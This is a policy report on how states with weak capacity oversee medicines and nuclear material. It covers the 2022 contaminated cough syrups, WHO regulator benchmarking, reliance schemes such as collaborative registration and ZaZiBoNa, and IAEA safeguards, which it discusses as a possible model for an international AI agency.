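More than 300 children in The Gambia, Indonesia and Uzbekistan died in 2022 from contaminated cough syrups, according to the German broadcaster DW. The syrups came from Indian and Indonesian manufacturers and contained high levels of diethylene glycol and ethylene glycol, industrial solvents that can cause kidney failure. OdishaBytes' *WHO, UNDOC Release Landmark Report On Contaminated Medicines* reports at least 25 documented incidents of such poisoning and more than 1,300 deaths in 90 years. Roughly a quarter of the known deaths therefore happened in 2022, although earlier outbreaks may have gone unrecorded.

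UNODC and WHO investigated eight such incidents in *Contaminated Medicines and Integrity of the Pharmaceutical Excipients Supply Chain* (2025), which Eglovitch (2025) summarises in *WHO, UN report uncovers supply chain weaknesses that contributed to patient deaths*. Excipients are a medicine's inactive ingredients, such as the glycerin or propylene glycol in a syrup. Some traders sold cheaper industrial-grade material labelled as pharmaceutical-grade. Manufacturers often bought on price and availability and did little to confirm where the material came from. Investigators who followed up intermediaries' invoices found fictitious addresses, rented offices and telephone numbers that nobody answered.

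A manufacturer can detect the poison by testing each delivery, and the regulator in the producing country is supposed to identify manufacturers that don't. The investigation criticised national regulators for doing too little quality testing and relying too heavily on suppliers' certificates, according to Roy, who covered it for Reuters. Supervision was often weaker still for medicines made only for export, which the producing country had not authorised for its own patients.

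Importing countries had the last chance to stop a bad batch, but some had no laboratory to send samples to. Cameroon, one of the eight cases, is in Central Africa, the only subregion in WHO's African progress report without a WHO-prequalified medicines laboratory.

An import check would not have helped everywhere, because Indonesian companies made some of the syrups that killed Indonesian children. *Killer cough syrups, zero accountability* (Goyal and Raju, 2026) recounts the news in October 2025 of more than 22 deaths linked to cough syrup in the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh. In both countries, the failure began with domestic manufacturers and the authorities that supervise them.

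Doctors and regulators were then slow to recognise what was happening, while parents could still buy the syrup. WHO training slides on these incidents list delays in linking kidney injuries to the medicines and difficulty getting timely and accurate laboratory results.

A more careful reading of the dossier would probably have made little difference, because the danger came from a swapped ingredient, not the approved formula. A state that puts all its effort into approvals could therefore miss every one of these poisonings. The missing checks were ingredient tests at the factory, inspections in the producing country, laboratory tests at the border and quick reporting from hospitals.

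More money and equipment would not have prevented all of them either. In two of the eight incidents, courts convicted government employees of taking bribes. Goyal and Raju found that three Indian companies linked to children's deaths had faced no consequences in India and were operating as before. In June 2026 the Indian government restricted cough syrups to patients with a prescription, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Cough Syrups To Be Available Only With Doctor's Prescription* (2026). This may reduce the number of children who take them, but doctors, like parents, cannot tell by looking whether a syrup contains diethylene glycol.

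### Good medicines that arrive late

A weak regulator can also do harm by delaying a good medicine. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, slow national registration was one reason some countries could not promptly approve and use vaccines, according to the preparedness study by Khadem Broojerdi and colleagues. In ordinary times, companies face different rules in each country, unclear procedures and frequent delays.

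Long waits can build up even when assessors are never idle and make no mistakes. A hypothetical authority has four assessors, each of whom works 220 days a year and needs 30 days to review a full dossier, so together they finish about 29 a year. If companies submit 60 a year, the backlog grows by about 31 a year. After three years, about 93 dossiers are in the queue, and a new one will wait more than three years before anyone opens it.

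If one of the waiting medicines would have prevented 100 deaths a year, a three-year wait leads to about 300 deaths, roughly as many as the syrups caused in 2022. But those deaths will be recorded as malaria or tuberculosis, no investigator will trace them to the regulator, and the families may never learn that a better medicine existed. Approving a dangerous product is much more likely to cause a scandal than delaying a useful one, so political pressure mostly pushes regulators towards caution.

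Review times for clinical trial applications suggest that authorities can cut such waits. The African Vaccine Regulatory Forum, a network of African regulators and ethics committees, used to take six months to a year to assess an application. WHO reports that it now takes 30 days for expedited applications and 10 to 15 days in emergencies. These new figures cover only urgent applications, so the improvement may be smaller for ordinary ones. Permission to run a trial is also an earlier step than permission to sell the medicine.

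### How much do the levels tell us?

Much of the evidence about weak regulators comes from the regulators themselves. In WHO's African Region, 45 authorities have scored themselves but only 15 have gone through formal benchmarking. In the preparedness study, 58 of the 84 states had only scored themselves, as had all ten authorities in the Central and West African study. These scores could be too high or too low, because an official may exaggerate capacity to please a minister or stress the gaps to attract aid. WHO staff review the evidence, which makes fabrication harder, but the preparedness study pools self-scored and formally assessed states, so its results do not show how far the two methods differ. Comparing both scores for the same authority would be a better test, but outsiders would struggle to do this because countries supplied their data on condition that WHO share nothing that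 could identify them.

Formal benchmarking has its own weakness, because WHO grades authorities after advising them and helping write their improvement plans. To guard against leniency, it has set up a group of independent experts who judge whether the findings support a proposed level 3 or 4. Mozambique was among the first countries to reach level 3 through this process. WHO also reassesses authorities that already hold a level. South Africa's regulator, SAHPRA (2026), announced that it had kept the level 3 for vaccines it first gained in 2022.

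A country's level can mislead people who forget which products it covers. Alfonso and colleagues list India and Indonesia, the two countries whose companies made the poisoned syrups, among the states at level 3. According to the blog post *WHO designates new WHO-Listed Authorities, strengthening global access to quality-assured medical products* (2025), India's level covers only vaccines, so it offered no assurance about cough syrup.

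The tool mostly examines an authority's laws, procedures, staff and work. A high level makes it reasonable to expect better medicines, but it does not prove that medicines have improved or that patients are better off. Alfonso and colleagues write that reaching level 3 by 2030 would improve the health of 203 million people in their ten countries, but that number appears to be the countries' projected population, not a measured benefit.

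The quality of medicines on sale would be a more direct measure. WHO surveys in 2019 and 2020 collected 1,700 samples in its African Region. Laboratories fully tested 437 antibiotics and antimalarials and found problems in 190 of them, or 43 percent. If the laboratories concentrated on suspicious samples and all the others were sound, only 11 percent of the 1,700 had problems, so a survey meant to judge regulators would need to choose its samples at random. It would also need to allow for wealth, because richer countries can afford both better regulators and better suppliers. Surveying countries such as Ghana and Zimbabwe before and after they reached level 3, alongside neighbours that stayed at level 1, would come closer to isolating the regulator's effect.

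## Can a country safely rely on another country's drug review?

When a company applies to sell a medicine in a small country, assessors elsewhere have often already reviewed it in full. The national regulator can rely on their review instead of repeating it. This practice dates back decades. WHO (2021) points to a certification scheme for traded medicines that it set up in 1969, and EU countries began recognising one another's approvals in 1995. A survey for an international group of regulators found reliance especially common among well-resourced authorities.

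### How much of the work a state can hand over

The lightest form of reliance is sharing reports. A regulator still does its own full review and makes its own decision, but it also reads another authority's report, for instance to see what worried the other assessors. WHO suggests starting with this because regulators come to trust each other by seeing each other's work.

In a joint assessment, a company sends the same application to several authorities at once. One authority might review the data on manufacturing quality, another the laboratory and animal studies, and another the clinical trials. The authorities discuss their findings and can send the company a single list of questions. Each country still does part of the assessment and makes its own decision.

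In an abridged review, the regulator starts from a finished report by a body it trusts and re-examines only some of the data. In a verification, which is shorter still, the regulator checks that the product is the same one and that the other body's conclusions hold locally. They might not hold, because local patients may have other illnesses or take other medicines, and a tablet that keeps for years in a cool climate may spoil in a hot one. The state leaves most of the scientific assessment to the other body, but it still examines the local questions and makes the decision itself.

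The strongest form of reliance is recognition, in which a regulator accepts another body's decision without further assessment. This usually requires a binding legal basis. Before two states can recognise each other's decisions, each must examine the other's system and show that the two are equivalent, which is always expensive and sometimes takes years. A state that recognises foreign approvals must still confirm that the product is the same as the one approved abroad, decide on the local label, watch for side effects, test medicines on the market and supervise its own factories.

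### Prequalification and collaborative registration

WHO began prequalifying vaccines in 1987 and now prequalifies six types of product. A manufacturer applies, and a WHO team assesses the dossier, inspects the factory and, for some products, arranges laboratory tests. UN agencies and governments use the results to decide what to buy. In September 2026, WHO extended prequalification to more medical devices, including contraceptives and new tools for tuberculosis screening (WHO, 2026).

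A prequalified medicine still needs registration in each country where a company wants to sell it. The collaborative registration procedure shortens this step. A company that chooses to use it submits the dossier that WHO has already approved, with small changes for local labels and paperwork. If the national regulator also agrees, WHO shares its confidential assessment, inspection and test reports through a secure website open only to named officials. The regulator does not have to repeat the full assessment or inspect the factory, as *What makes joint assessment procedures attractive to the innovative industry* explains. It can still refuse to register the product. According to WHO's *Collaborative Registration Procedure for prequalified medicines and vaccines*, the regulator undertakes to decide within 90 days of receiving the reports and to announce its decision within another 30.

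A parallel procedure uses reports from trusted national regulators instead of WHO's own. Under this procedure, the manufacturer decides whether information can be shared (WHO, 2018), so a regulator that wants to see a report may be unable to.

Zimbabwe and nine other countries piloted collaborative registration in 2012. Zimbabwe later quickly approved two HIV prevention products, a vaginal ring containing dapivirine and a long-acting injection of cabotegravir, and *Efficient regulatory approval of two novel HIV prevention interventions* attributes much of that speed to WHO prequalification. *The World Health Organization Prequalification Program and Clinical Pharmacology in 2030*, two of whose authors worked for the Gates Foundation, reports that collaborative registration had produced 403 registrations in 36 countries and the Caribbean Community by about 2018.

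### European opinions on medicines for other countries

A country can rely on another's review only if that review exists, and companies have little reason to seek European approval for medicines that treat diseases rare in Europe. Since 2004, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) has therefore given scientific opinions on medicines intended for use outside the EU, under a scheme now called EU-Medicines for all (formerly Article 58). EMA's assessors review the evidence with WHO and regulators from the countries where companies plan to sell the medicine, who know the local disease and patients.

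After EMA gives a medicine a favourable opinion, each country still decides whether to allow its sale. A country can use the parallel collaborative procedure to work from EMA's assessment.

### Joint reviews in Africa

Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia began reviewing medicines together in October 2013, in an arrangement called ZaZiBoNa. *Regulatory Authority Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the ZaZiBoNa Collaborative* reports that the region's regulators had until then struggled separately with large backlogs, staff turnover and too little expertise in certain kinds of medicine. All 16 countries of the Southern African Development Community now take part, and nine were active participants at the time of the study.

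With the company's consent, the authorities in ZaZiBoNa share the assessment and reach a joint recommendation. The recommendation is not binding, unlike a decision in the EU's central system, which binds the member states. ZaZiBoNa also has no legal existence, so it depends on national offices for much of its administration. *Evaluation of the Good Review Practices* found that countries sometimes sent a company their questions about the same product at different times, which delayed registration and kept the company from entering several markets together.

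A treaty created the African Medicines Agency, which opened in Kigali in October 2025. Its director general, Delese Mimi Darko, said in July 2026 that 33 of the African Union's 55 members had ratified the treaty (Adepoju, 2026, *Africa's New Medicines Regulator Wants to be More than Another Approval Channel*). The agency plans to review vaccines, complex products and medicines of public health importance, and to leave paracetamol and ordinary antibiotics to national authorities. At first, most of its assessors will come from African regulators at WHO's maturity level 3. National authorities will still have to check that the products entering their countries are the ones the agency approved.

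A pilot run by the agency's predecessor gives some idea of how strict such reviews might be. According to EMA's *African Medicines Agency (African Union)*, African assessors evaluated 21 products between November 2023 and October 2025. They listed 12 as suitable for the continent and rejected two, and companies withdrew the other seven. EMA paid for the assessment of ten products, and the Gates Foundation also contributed funding. Only 57 percent of the products were listed, so the assessors evidently reviewed applications critically, although companies may also withdraw for commercial reasons.

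### How much time does reliance save?

*Speeding Access to Vaccines and Medicines in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* examined products that WHO prequalified between 2009 and 2012, before these channels were widely used. The last of 20 countries in sub-Saharan Africa typically registered a product four to seven years after the company first applied to any regulator. One reason for the delay was that regulators repeated technical reviews that others had already done.

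Collaborative registration has cut the national part of this wait to a median of 90 days, according to Rethink Priorities' *An overview of WHO Prequalification*. The usual process takes about two years, which the group calls a conservative estimate. WHO reported in 2025 that countries had registered 38 diagnostic tests in an average of 71 days.

WHO also saves time by relying on other regulators. Researchers from Duke University and the Global Health Technologies Coalition (GHTC) studied two dozen prequalified products. According to GHTC's *New report credits WHO with reforms that accelerate access to health innovations*, prequalification took an average of 17 months through the ordinary process and six months when a trusted regulator had already approved the product.

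The gain from ZaZiBoNa is less certain. By December 2021 its members had assessed 333 applications, with a median of 12 months to a recommendation, according to *Pharmaceutical Industry Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the ZaZiBoNa Collaborative*. An earlier survey of the region's authorities, *A rapid assessment of the National Regulatory Systems for medical products*, put the average time to registration at about 501 days. The joint median is about 136 days shorter, but it doesn't include the time each country then takes to register the drug. A country that took five months to act on a recommendation would lose all the time saved. The 12-month median also exceeds the group's own target of 330 calendar days for approval.

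*Regulatory registration timelines of generic medicines in South Africa* reports that the median time to finalise a generic medicine application fell from 1,470 days under the country's old regulator to 501 days between 2019 and 2022, and then to 68 days in a pilot. The pilot also adjusted the depth of each review to the product's risk, so reliance on other countries' reviews can explain at most part of its speed.

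Most of these comparisons make reliance look somewhat better than it is. Companies choose which products to put through the fast channels, and presumably pick those with complete dossiers and few problems. The 90 days also start only after prequalification, when the regulator receives WHO's reports. Still, these effects can't easily explain a fall from two years to three months.

None of these figures measures safety. To find out whether reliance is safe, researchers would have to compare recalls, failed quality tests and serious side effects among medicines approved through fast and slow channels. WHO encourages regulators to measure the effects of reliance, but it suggests measuring money saved, products reaching the market, time taken and staff moved to riskier work.

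### What five assessors can do in a year

Suppose a regulator has five assessors who each work 200 days a year, 1,000 days in total. If a full review takes 60 working days and a verification takes five, the assessors can complete 16 full reviews or 200 verifications a year.

Now suppose companies submit 100 applications a year, and a trusted body has already reviewed 91 of the products. If the regulator reviews everything in full, 84 applications are still waiting at the end of the year. If it instead verifies the 91, that takes 455 days and leaves 545, enough for full reviews of the nine that nobody else has examined. These might be medicines from local factories, which no foreign regulator has reason to review.

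The result depends heavily on how often five days are enough. If 30 of the 91 products differ from the reviewed version or arrive with a report too thin to use, and each takes 20 days instead of five, the regulator loses 450 days and has time for one full review instead of nine. Complete reports and identical products therefore matter nearly as much to a small authority as the number of assessors it employs.

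### How a regulator comes to be trusted

For years, buyers and regulators relied on what WHO called "stringent regulatory authorities". The label depended on a regulator's connection to the ICH, an international body that harmonises technical requirements for medicines. It covered the ICH's regulatory members (the European Commission, the United States and Japan), its observers from Switzerland and Canada, and countries such as Australia and Norway that had a binding recognition agreement with a member. Only a regulator's status before 23 October 2015 counted, so one that improved afterwards could not qualify. The definition did not require anyone to check how well these authorities did their work.

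WHO has replaced the label with a list of "WHO-listed authorities". A regulator volunteers, goes through benchmarking that sets its maturity level, and then has its performance evaluated separately. An outside advisory group makes a recommendation to WHO, according to WHO's 2024 announcement of new listings. The July 2025 edition of the list (WHO, 2025) gives the product types and regulatory functions that each entry covers and has a column for renewal dates.

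In December 2025, WHO added the Australian and Indonesian regulators to its list, bringing it to 41 authorities from 39 countries (WHO, 2025). By then, all the authorities formerly classed as stringent had moved to the new system. Indonesia's was the first stand-alone agency from a middle-income country on the list. Companies under its supervision had made some of the contaminated cough syrups of 2022, and WHO singled out the agency's oversight of vaccines in its announcement. A foreign regulator should therefore check what the listing covers before relying on it for an Indonesian medicine.

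For medical devices, WHO has so far returned to something like its old method, listing regulators before evaluating their performance. Its interim list of 1 July 2026 names 12 authorities, including those of Brazil, China, Russia, Singapore and the United States, as well as the European network (WHO, 2026). According to its notes to the list, WHO drew the names from regulators that its prequalification programme already recognised and from the management committee of an international regulators' forum. *WHO announces first global list of medical device regulators* (Eglovitch, 2026) nevertheless describes the system as recognising bodies that have demonstrated effective oversight. The interim list stays valid for five years after WHO publishes guidance for the performance evaluations, and WHO leaves responsibility for using the list with the user.

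### Different patients and different products

A trusted regulator weighs benefits and risks for its own population, and its decision may be wrong for another country. Imagine a vaccine that kills one in every 100,000 people who receive it. In a rich country where the disease is rare and hospitals treat it well, the vaccine also prevents one death per 100,000, and the regulator reasonably refuses it. In a poorer country it would prevent 40. If that country's regulator copied the refusal, 39 more people would die for every 100,000 the country could have vaccinated. Copying an approval can also be a mistake, if the medicine's benefits depend on blood tests that local clinics cannot do.

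WHO says the relying authority should always ask whether the assessment applies locally, and the manufacturer should supply evidence where conditions differ. When EMA gives opinions for other countries, it goes further by including local regulators in the review itself. WHO's advice works well when someone notices that local conditions differ. WHO expects senior staff who can interpret foreign evidence to do this, but the weakest authorities tend to lack such staff. The states with the most to gain from reliance may therefore also be the most likely to apply a foreign verdict where it does not fit.

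The product that arrives may also differ from the one the trusted body reviewed. A company might make it in another factory or buy an ingredient from a cheaper supplier. WHO therefore makes "sameness" a condition of all reliance. The product must have the same composition, strength, form, manufacturing process and suppliers of active ingredients, and its inactive ingredients must be of the same quality. For diagnostic tests, the product codes, packaging and instructions must also match. *Improving the efficiency of the regulatory approvals of HIV in vitro diagnostics* points out that some honest manufacturers cannot meet these conditions because countries demand different labels.

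This check relies mostly on documents supplied by the manufacturer. It will detect a formula change that the company discloses, but not industrial solvent mislabelled as a pharmaceutical ingredient, which some makers of the contaminated syrups received. Some of those syrups were made only for export and had no approval in the country where they were made, so a regulator that asked for the original review would at least have learned that none existed. Detecting a bad batch requires laboratory tests, which countries can also share. EMA is funding a pilot, due to run until 2027, in which African laboratories would accept one another's results.

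The versions of a product sold in different countries can also diverge after approval. If a regulator relies on a foreign review for the initial approval but handles later changes alone, it may accept a new manufacturing process that the original reviewer refused, or miss a safety warning that the reviewer added. WHO advises regulators to keep relying on the original reviewer for those changes as long as the product is the same in both countries.

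### Does reliance weaken the state that relies, and what if the trusted body fails?

Assessors who only verify other people's conclusions may never learn to reach their own. In the example above, five assessors share nine full reviews a year, fewer than two each, which may not be enough practice. A finance minister may also conclude that a regulator that relies on other countries' reviews needs fewer staff. WHO warns against using reliance to cut resources and wants regulators to plan their funding so that reliance does not damage their finances or competence.

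Zimbabwe's experience is encouraging. The country was an early user of collaborative registration and a founder of ZaZiBoNa, its staff took part in WHO's own dossier assessments and factory inspections, and its regulator is now one of the most highly graded in Africa. This one case does not establish that reliance caused the success, since Zimbabwe may have joined these schemes because its regulator was already among the stronger ones. But its assessors learned by doing reviews alongside others, which suggests that a state worried about losing skill should spend some of its time on joint assessments, not all of it on verification. Many of the people who carry out prequalification for WHO are African, so in Darko's view Africa has the expertise but coordinates it poorly.

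Reliance also makes many countries depend on the same reviewer. If 20 national regulators each miss a certain kind of defect 30 percent of the time, an average of six will approve a medicine with that defect. If all 20 instead rely on a better regulator that misses 5 percent, the average falls to one, but five out of every 100 such medicines are approved in all 20 countries and the other 95 in none. If the trusted regulator deteriorates until it also misses 30 percent, the average returns to six, the same as when each country did its own review.

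Funding problems could start such a decline. According to WHO's guidance on good regulatory practice, a government can influence a regulator funded by general tax revenue by cutting its resources, and this is easier when the funding is granted year by year. Manufacturers' fees cover only about 30 percent of the cost of prequalification, according to Rethink Priorities, so the programme depends on other funders. Adepoju found no detailed public breakdown of the African Medicines Agency's budget, staff or long-term income.

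A relying state has some protection if it names several reference authorities and reviews the list regularly. Renewal dates for WHO-listed authorities help, but a regulator can lose its best assessors well before its next renewal. The state should also find out who did the original assessment, because approvals from three different countries could all be based on the work of one team. WHO recommends relying on the first assessment, but it accepts that a regulator may sometimes rely on a decision that itself relied on another.

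## How do nuclear safeguards work in states with little capacity of their own?

The IAEA is the usual model in proposals for an international AI agency. Treaties divide the work of nuclear safeguards between the IAEA and each state, whereas a drug regulator can choose how much of another body's review to use. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) requires members without nuclear weapons to conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, covering all the nuclear material in the country. The state accounts for the material and reports on it, and the IAEA independently verifies the reports.

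The state's share of the work is mostly administrative. As Mutluer explains in *Working together to meet safeguards obligations*, the state must keep records of all the nuclear material it receives, produces and ships, report to the IAEA and host inspections. To do this, it needs a national safeguards authority, often a small office inside the nuclear regulator, with the legal power to make reactors, mines and universities declare what they hold. The IAEA provides the inspectors, instruments and laboratories, so a state that cannot afford to analyse uranium samples can still take part if it keeps track of its nuclear material.

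### From declaration to conclusion

A hypothetical state has one small research reactor and a university that keeps a few kilograms of uranium compounds. When the state's safeguards agreement takes effect, the national authority sends the IAEA a list of all the country's nuclear material, along with the reactor's design. Inspectors visit to check that the reactor matches the design. From then on, the operator records every receipt and shipment, and the authority reports each change within 30 days of the end of the month in which it happened. About once a year, the operator takes a physical inventory and the authority reports the result.

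IAEA inspectors compare the operator's records with the state's reports, count the fuel elements, check their serial numbers and measure the radiation from some of them. They may also install cameras or seal containers. If a seal is intact at the next visit, they don't have to measure the contents again. In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, collected nearly 1,000 samples and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

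Laboratories analyse small samples of nuclear material to confirm that it has the declared composition. They also analyse environmental samples, typically dust wiped from surfaces. A few particles of highly enriched uranium in a building that should contain only natural uranium would need an explanation. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes a network that includes 26 qualified laboratories in 13 countries and the European Commission. Nuclear samples from Cameroon can go to the same laboratories as samples from Germany, whereas Central Africa has no WHO-prequalified laboratory for testing medicines.

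At IAEA headquarters in Vienna, analysts compare the state's declarations with the inspectors' findings, satellite images and trade data. The agency then draws a conclusion about the state for that year. At a minimum, it tries to establish that the declared material remained in peaceful use.

The IAEA visits some states more often than others. Its analysts map the routes by which a state could obtain material for a weapon and estimate whether each would take up to two years, two to five years, or longer. The IAEA checks faster routes more often and more intensively. By mid-2025 it had applied the latest version of this method to 45 states, and in almost all of them the expected number of field visits stayed the same or fell.

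### Material unaccounted for

At plants that handle nuclear material as powder, liquid or gas, inspectors check whether the accounts balance:

material unaccounted for = opening inventory + additions − removals − closing physical inventory

Suppose a fuel plant begins the year with 120 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships 290 kg. Its books show 130 kg. The operator then stops production, weighs and samples everything in the building, and finds 129.1 kg:

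120 + 300 − 290 − 129.1 = 0.9 kg

The 0.9 kg can be missing without theft. Some plutonium sticks to pipes, and scales and chemical analyses are never exact, so a plant with no theft may even find slightly more than its books show. Suppose the combined measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.8 kg. If inspectors raise an alarm only when more than 1.3 kg is missing, a plant with no theft will trigger a false alarm in about 5 percent of years. A 0.9 kg shortfall would not trigger an alarm.

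Inspectors also compare the result with the IAEA's "significant quantity", roughly the amount that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of uranium-235. If a thief took 8 kg from this plant in a year, the loss would be ten times the standard deviation, and the inspectors would almost certainly notice.

At a plant ten times larger with equally accurate instruments, the standard deviation rises to 8 kg and the alarm line to about 13 kg. A thief who took 8 kg would set off the alarm only about one time in four. At large plants, the IAEA therefore also relies heavily on cameras, seals and instruments that run unattended.

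Few states with weak national authorities have plants that process nuclear material in bulk. Fuel for a research reactor comes in separate elements with serial numbers, so an inspector can count them, and none should be missing. This keeps the accounting simple where skilled staff are scarce. But it works because nuclear material can be counted and weighed, and it is debatable whether AI has any measurable counterpart.

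### Material that a state does not declare

Inspectors can use a material balance to detect losses only from the stock that a state has declared. Before 1991, they regularly checked Iraq's declared material under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, partly in other buildings at a site they visited. *Treaty Verification*, a tutorial from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), cites three events as showing that the IAEA needed more tools: the discovery of Iraq's programme, South Africa's announcement that it had dismantled a secret weapons programme, and North Korea's failure to provide accurate declarations.

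In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model text for an Additional Protocol, which a state can add to its safeguards agreement. The state must then also report on uranium mines, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, exports of specialised equipment and every building at its nuclear sites. Inspectors can visit more places, usually at 24 hours' notice, and take environmental samples there.

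This access allows the IAEA to look for undeclared material and activities. If it finds no sign of them and has no open questions, it can draw the "broader conclusion" that all of a state's nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. For 2025 it did so for 75 states and was still evaluating another 63, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)*, delivered to the IAEA's board in June 2026. The broader conclusion, like a test that finds no problems in an AI model, depends partly on how thoroughly the reviewer was able to look.

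States can decline the Additional Protocol. Geo News' *Saudi Arabia preparing to grant IAEA more intrusive powers* (2026) reports that the United States and Saudi Arabia signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in July 2026 that does not include it, although the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said that other measures in preparation came close. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps* reports that the agreement permits inspections at as little as two hours' notice, but only at declared nuclear sites. Inspections limited to declared sites would not have found what Iraq was hiding elsewhere.

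The IAEA's counts for 30 June 2025 give the following picture:

| Type of agreement | States | What the IAEA can normally check |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive, with an Additional Protocol | 138 | All declared material, with wider access to look for undeclared material and activities |
| Comprehensive, without an Additional Protocol | 45 | All declared material |
| Voluntary offer (China, France, Russia, Britain, the United States) | 5 | Facilities selected from those the state offers |
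| Item-specific (India, Israel, Pakistan) | 3 | Only the material, facilities and equipment named in the agreement |
| Total | 191 | |

At the end of 2024, the only states without nuclear weapons that still lacked a comprehensive safeguards agreement were Equatorial Guinea, Guinea, Somalia and South Sudan, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Guinea and Somalia have since brought agreements and Additional Protocols into force.

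The five states that the NPT recognises as having nuclear weapons have the lightest obligations. They all have Additional Protocols, but the IAEA does not have access to all their nuclear facilities. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reports that the IAEA's conclusion for these states covers only material in the selected facilities. Ghana has to account for all its nuclear material, while the United States, which has far more material and far more people to account for it, does not have to open its weapons programme to inspectors.

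### Lighter duties for states with little material

Inspecting a country that has only a few grams of plutonium would waste its officials' time and the IAEA's money, so such states can add a small quantities protocol to their safeguards agreement. *How States Benefit from Amending or Rescinding Small Quantities Protocols* (Mayhew and Pirnavskaia, 2022) explains that the protocol is meant to reduce the burden on these states while keeping the IAEA's conclusions about them sound.

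To qualify, a state must have no nuclear material in a facility such as a reactor, and no more than:

- 1 kg of plutonium and enriched uranium combined, with enriched uranium counted at less than its full weight
- 10 tonnes of natural uranium
- 20 tonnes of depleted uranium
- 20 tonnes of thorium

The limits are much looser for natural uranium because a state would need a reactor or an enrichment plant to turn it into weapons material. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2024), the protocol suspends most of the second part of the comprehensive agreement, which contains the detailed provisions on inspections and reports. The state must still keep a national accounting system.

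The protocol's original standard text, from 1974, suspended too many safeguards, including a state's duty to send an initial report on all its nuclear material and the IAEA's right to verify anything in the country. The IAEA therefore had to take a state's word that it held only small quantities. A state could also keep the protocol while building a reactor, and had to notify the IAEA only six months before bringing nuclear material into it.

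The IAEA's board revised the protocol's text in September 2005. A state with the revised protocol must send the initial report, accept inspections and tell the IAEA as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility. A state that already has a facility or plans one no longer qualifies. States with the revised protocol are still exempt from most routine reporting, so the IAEA can check small holdings with fairly little work for the state.

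Each state had to agree to the change in an exchange of letters. 核物質管理センター (2022), Japan's nuclear material control centre, counted 31 states still using the old text in June 2020. Five years later, 13 states had the old text and 86 had the new one. Small quantities protocols thus covered 99 of the 183 states with comprehensive agreements, or 54 percent.

The IAEA has responded by declining to draw conclusions about states that still have the old protocol. For 2024 it drew conclusions for 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards, and the other 15 all had the old protocol, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. In June 2026 the Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations in Vienna was still urging the remaining states to amend or cancel theirs (*Agenda item 5(c)*, 2026).

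Signing a letter costs almost nothing, so lack of money alone cannot explain a delay of two decades. But after signing, a state has to find and list all the nuclear material in the country, and a government without a working safeguards authority may prefer to leave the letter unanswered. The holdouts are easy to identify because the IAEA publishes the status of every agreement, whereas nobody can compile such a list for the weapons reviews that Article 36 requires.

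### Weak national authorities and late reports

The IAEA's *Progress brief Year 1 of the 2024–2026 cycle* acknowledges that many states have limited legal frameworks and insufficient technical expertise and resources. Some national authorities lack the powers or tools to supervise nuclear material accounting or to meet the requirements of their safeguards agreements. The Additional Protocol adds to their work because they have to gather information from companies and laboratories that may never have dealt with them.

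Late reports are one result of limited capacity. In its June 2026 statement, *IAEA6月理事会(議題5(c) 2025年保障措置実施報告(SIR))ステートメント*, the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna listed delayed and omitted reports among the continuing problems and asked the states concerned to act as soon as possible.

Suppose a university imports 3 kg of a uranium compound and its country's two-person safeguards authority does not hear about it. The exporting state reports the shipment to the IAEA, but the importing state does not. The IAEA then has to write letters and perhaps send an inspector to find the compound in a university storeroom. It can't ignore the discrepancy, because a government hiding an import would also fail to report it. Weak national authorities therefore create work for the IAEA and make real concealment harder to notice.

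The number of weak authorities is difficult to determine. The IAEA assesses their performance partly through a questionnaire, but it does not publish grades like WHO's maturity levels for drug regulators. It also keeps the reports of its advisory missions confidential, as Yamada notes in *Fulfilling safeguards obligations with IAEA assistance*. Confidentiality may make governments more willing to admit problems, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether help has gone to the states that need it most.

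### Training, advice and COMPASS

The IAEA has long offered training. In the year to June 2025, it trained more than 358 experts from 147 states, and its e-learning platform had over 14,800 registered users. A nine-month traineeship for young professionals has had 191 participants from 75 states since 1983. Courses like these can reach almost every country, but one trained official will achieve little if the safeguards authority has no legal power to demand records.

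States can also ask for an advisory mission. IAEA staff and outside experts read the country's laws and procedures, interview officials and watch how reactors and other sites account for their nuclear material. They then agree on an action plan with the government. By late 2021 the IAEA had carried out 24 such missions in 23 countries. Tajikistan, which hosted one, now runs training courses for its neighbours.

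In 2020 the IAEA launched COMPASS, a programme that gives each country a multi-year plan combining legal advice, training, software, equipment and expert help. Its pilot ran until March 2023 in Guatemala, Jordan, Malaysia, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and Uzbekistan. The IAEA's *COMPASS* counts 96 activities across the seven states, all of which adopted new laws, regulations or procedures. An official at Malaysia's nuclear agency called the programme a "game changer" and said it had helped the agency identify gaps, review its regulations and improve staff training.

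The second group (Bangladesh, Bolivia, Cameroon and Ghana) began in January 2024. The IAEA first used an advisory mission to identify each country's needs, then matched the country with up to three partner states that had suitable experience. It delivered 16 activities in the first year. Bangladesh received the most practical help, including training in nuclear accounting and a mock inspection at its Rooppur nuclear power plant. The IAEA also reviewed Ghana's nuclear law and helped officials there write procedures. Xinhua reported in November 2026 that this first regular cycle was complete.

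COMPASS probably helped these countries, since many weak authorities lack the kinds of laws and procedures it helped introduce. But the published evidence consists mostly of activities completed, rules adopted and praise from participants. Comparing the share of each country's reports that arrived on time and without errors before and after the programme would be more informative. The IAEA plans a long-term evaluation of COMPASS's effect on national accounting systems, which could include such a comparison.

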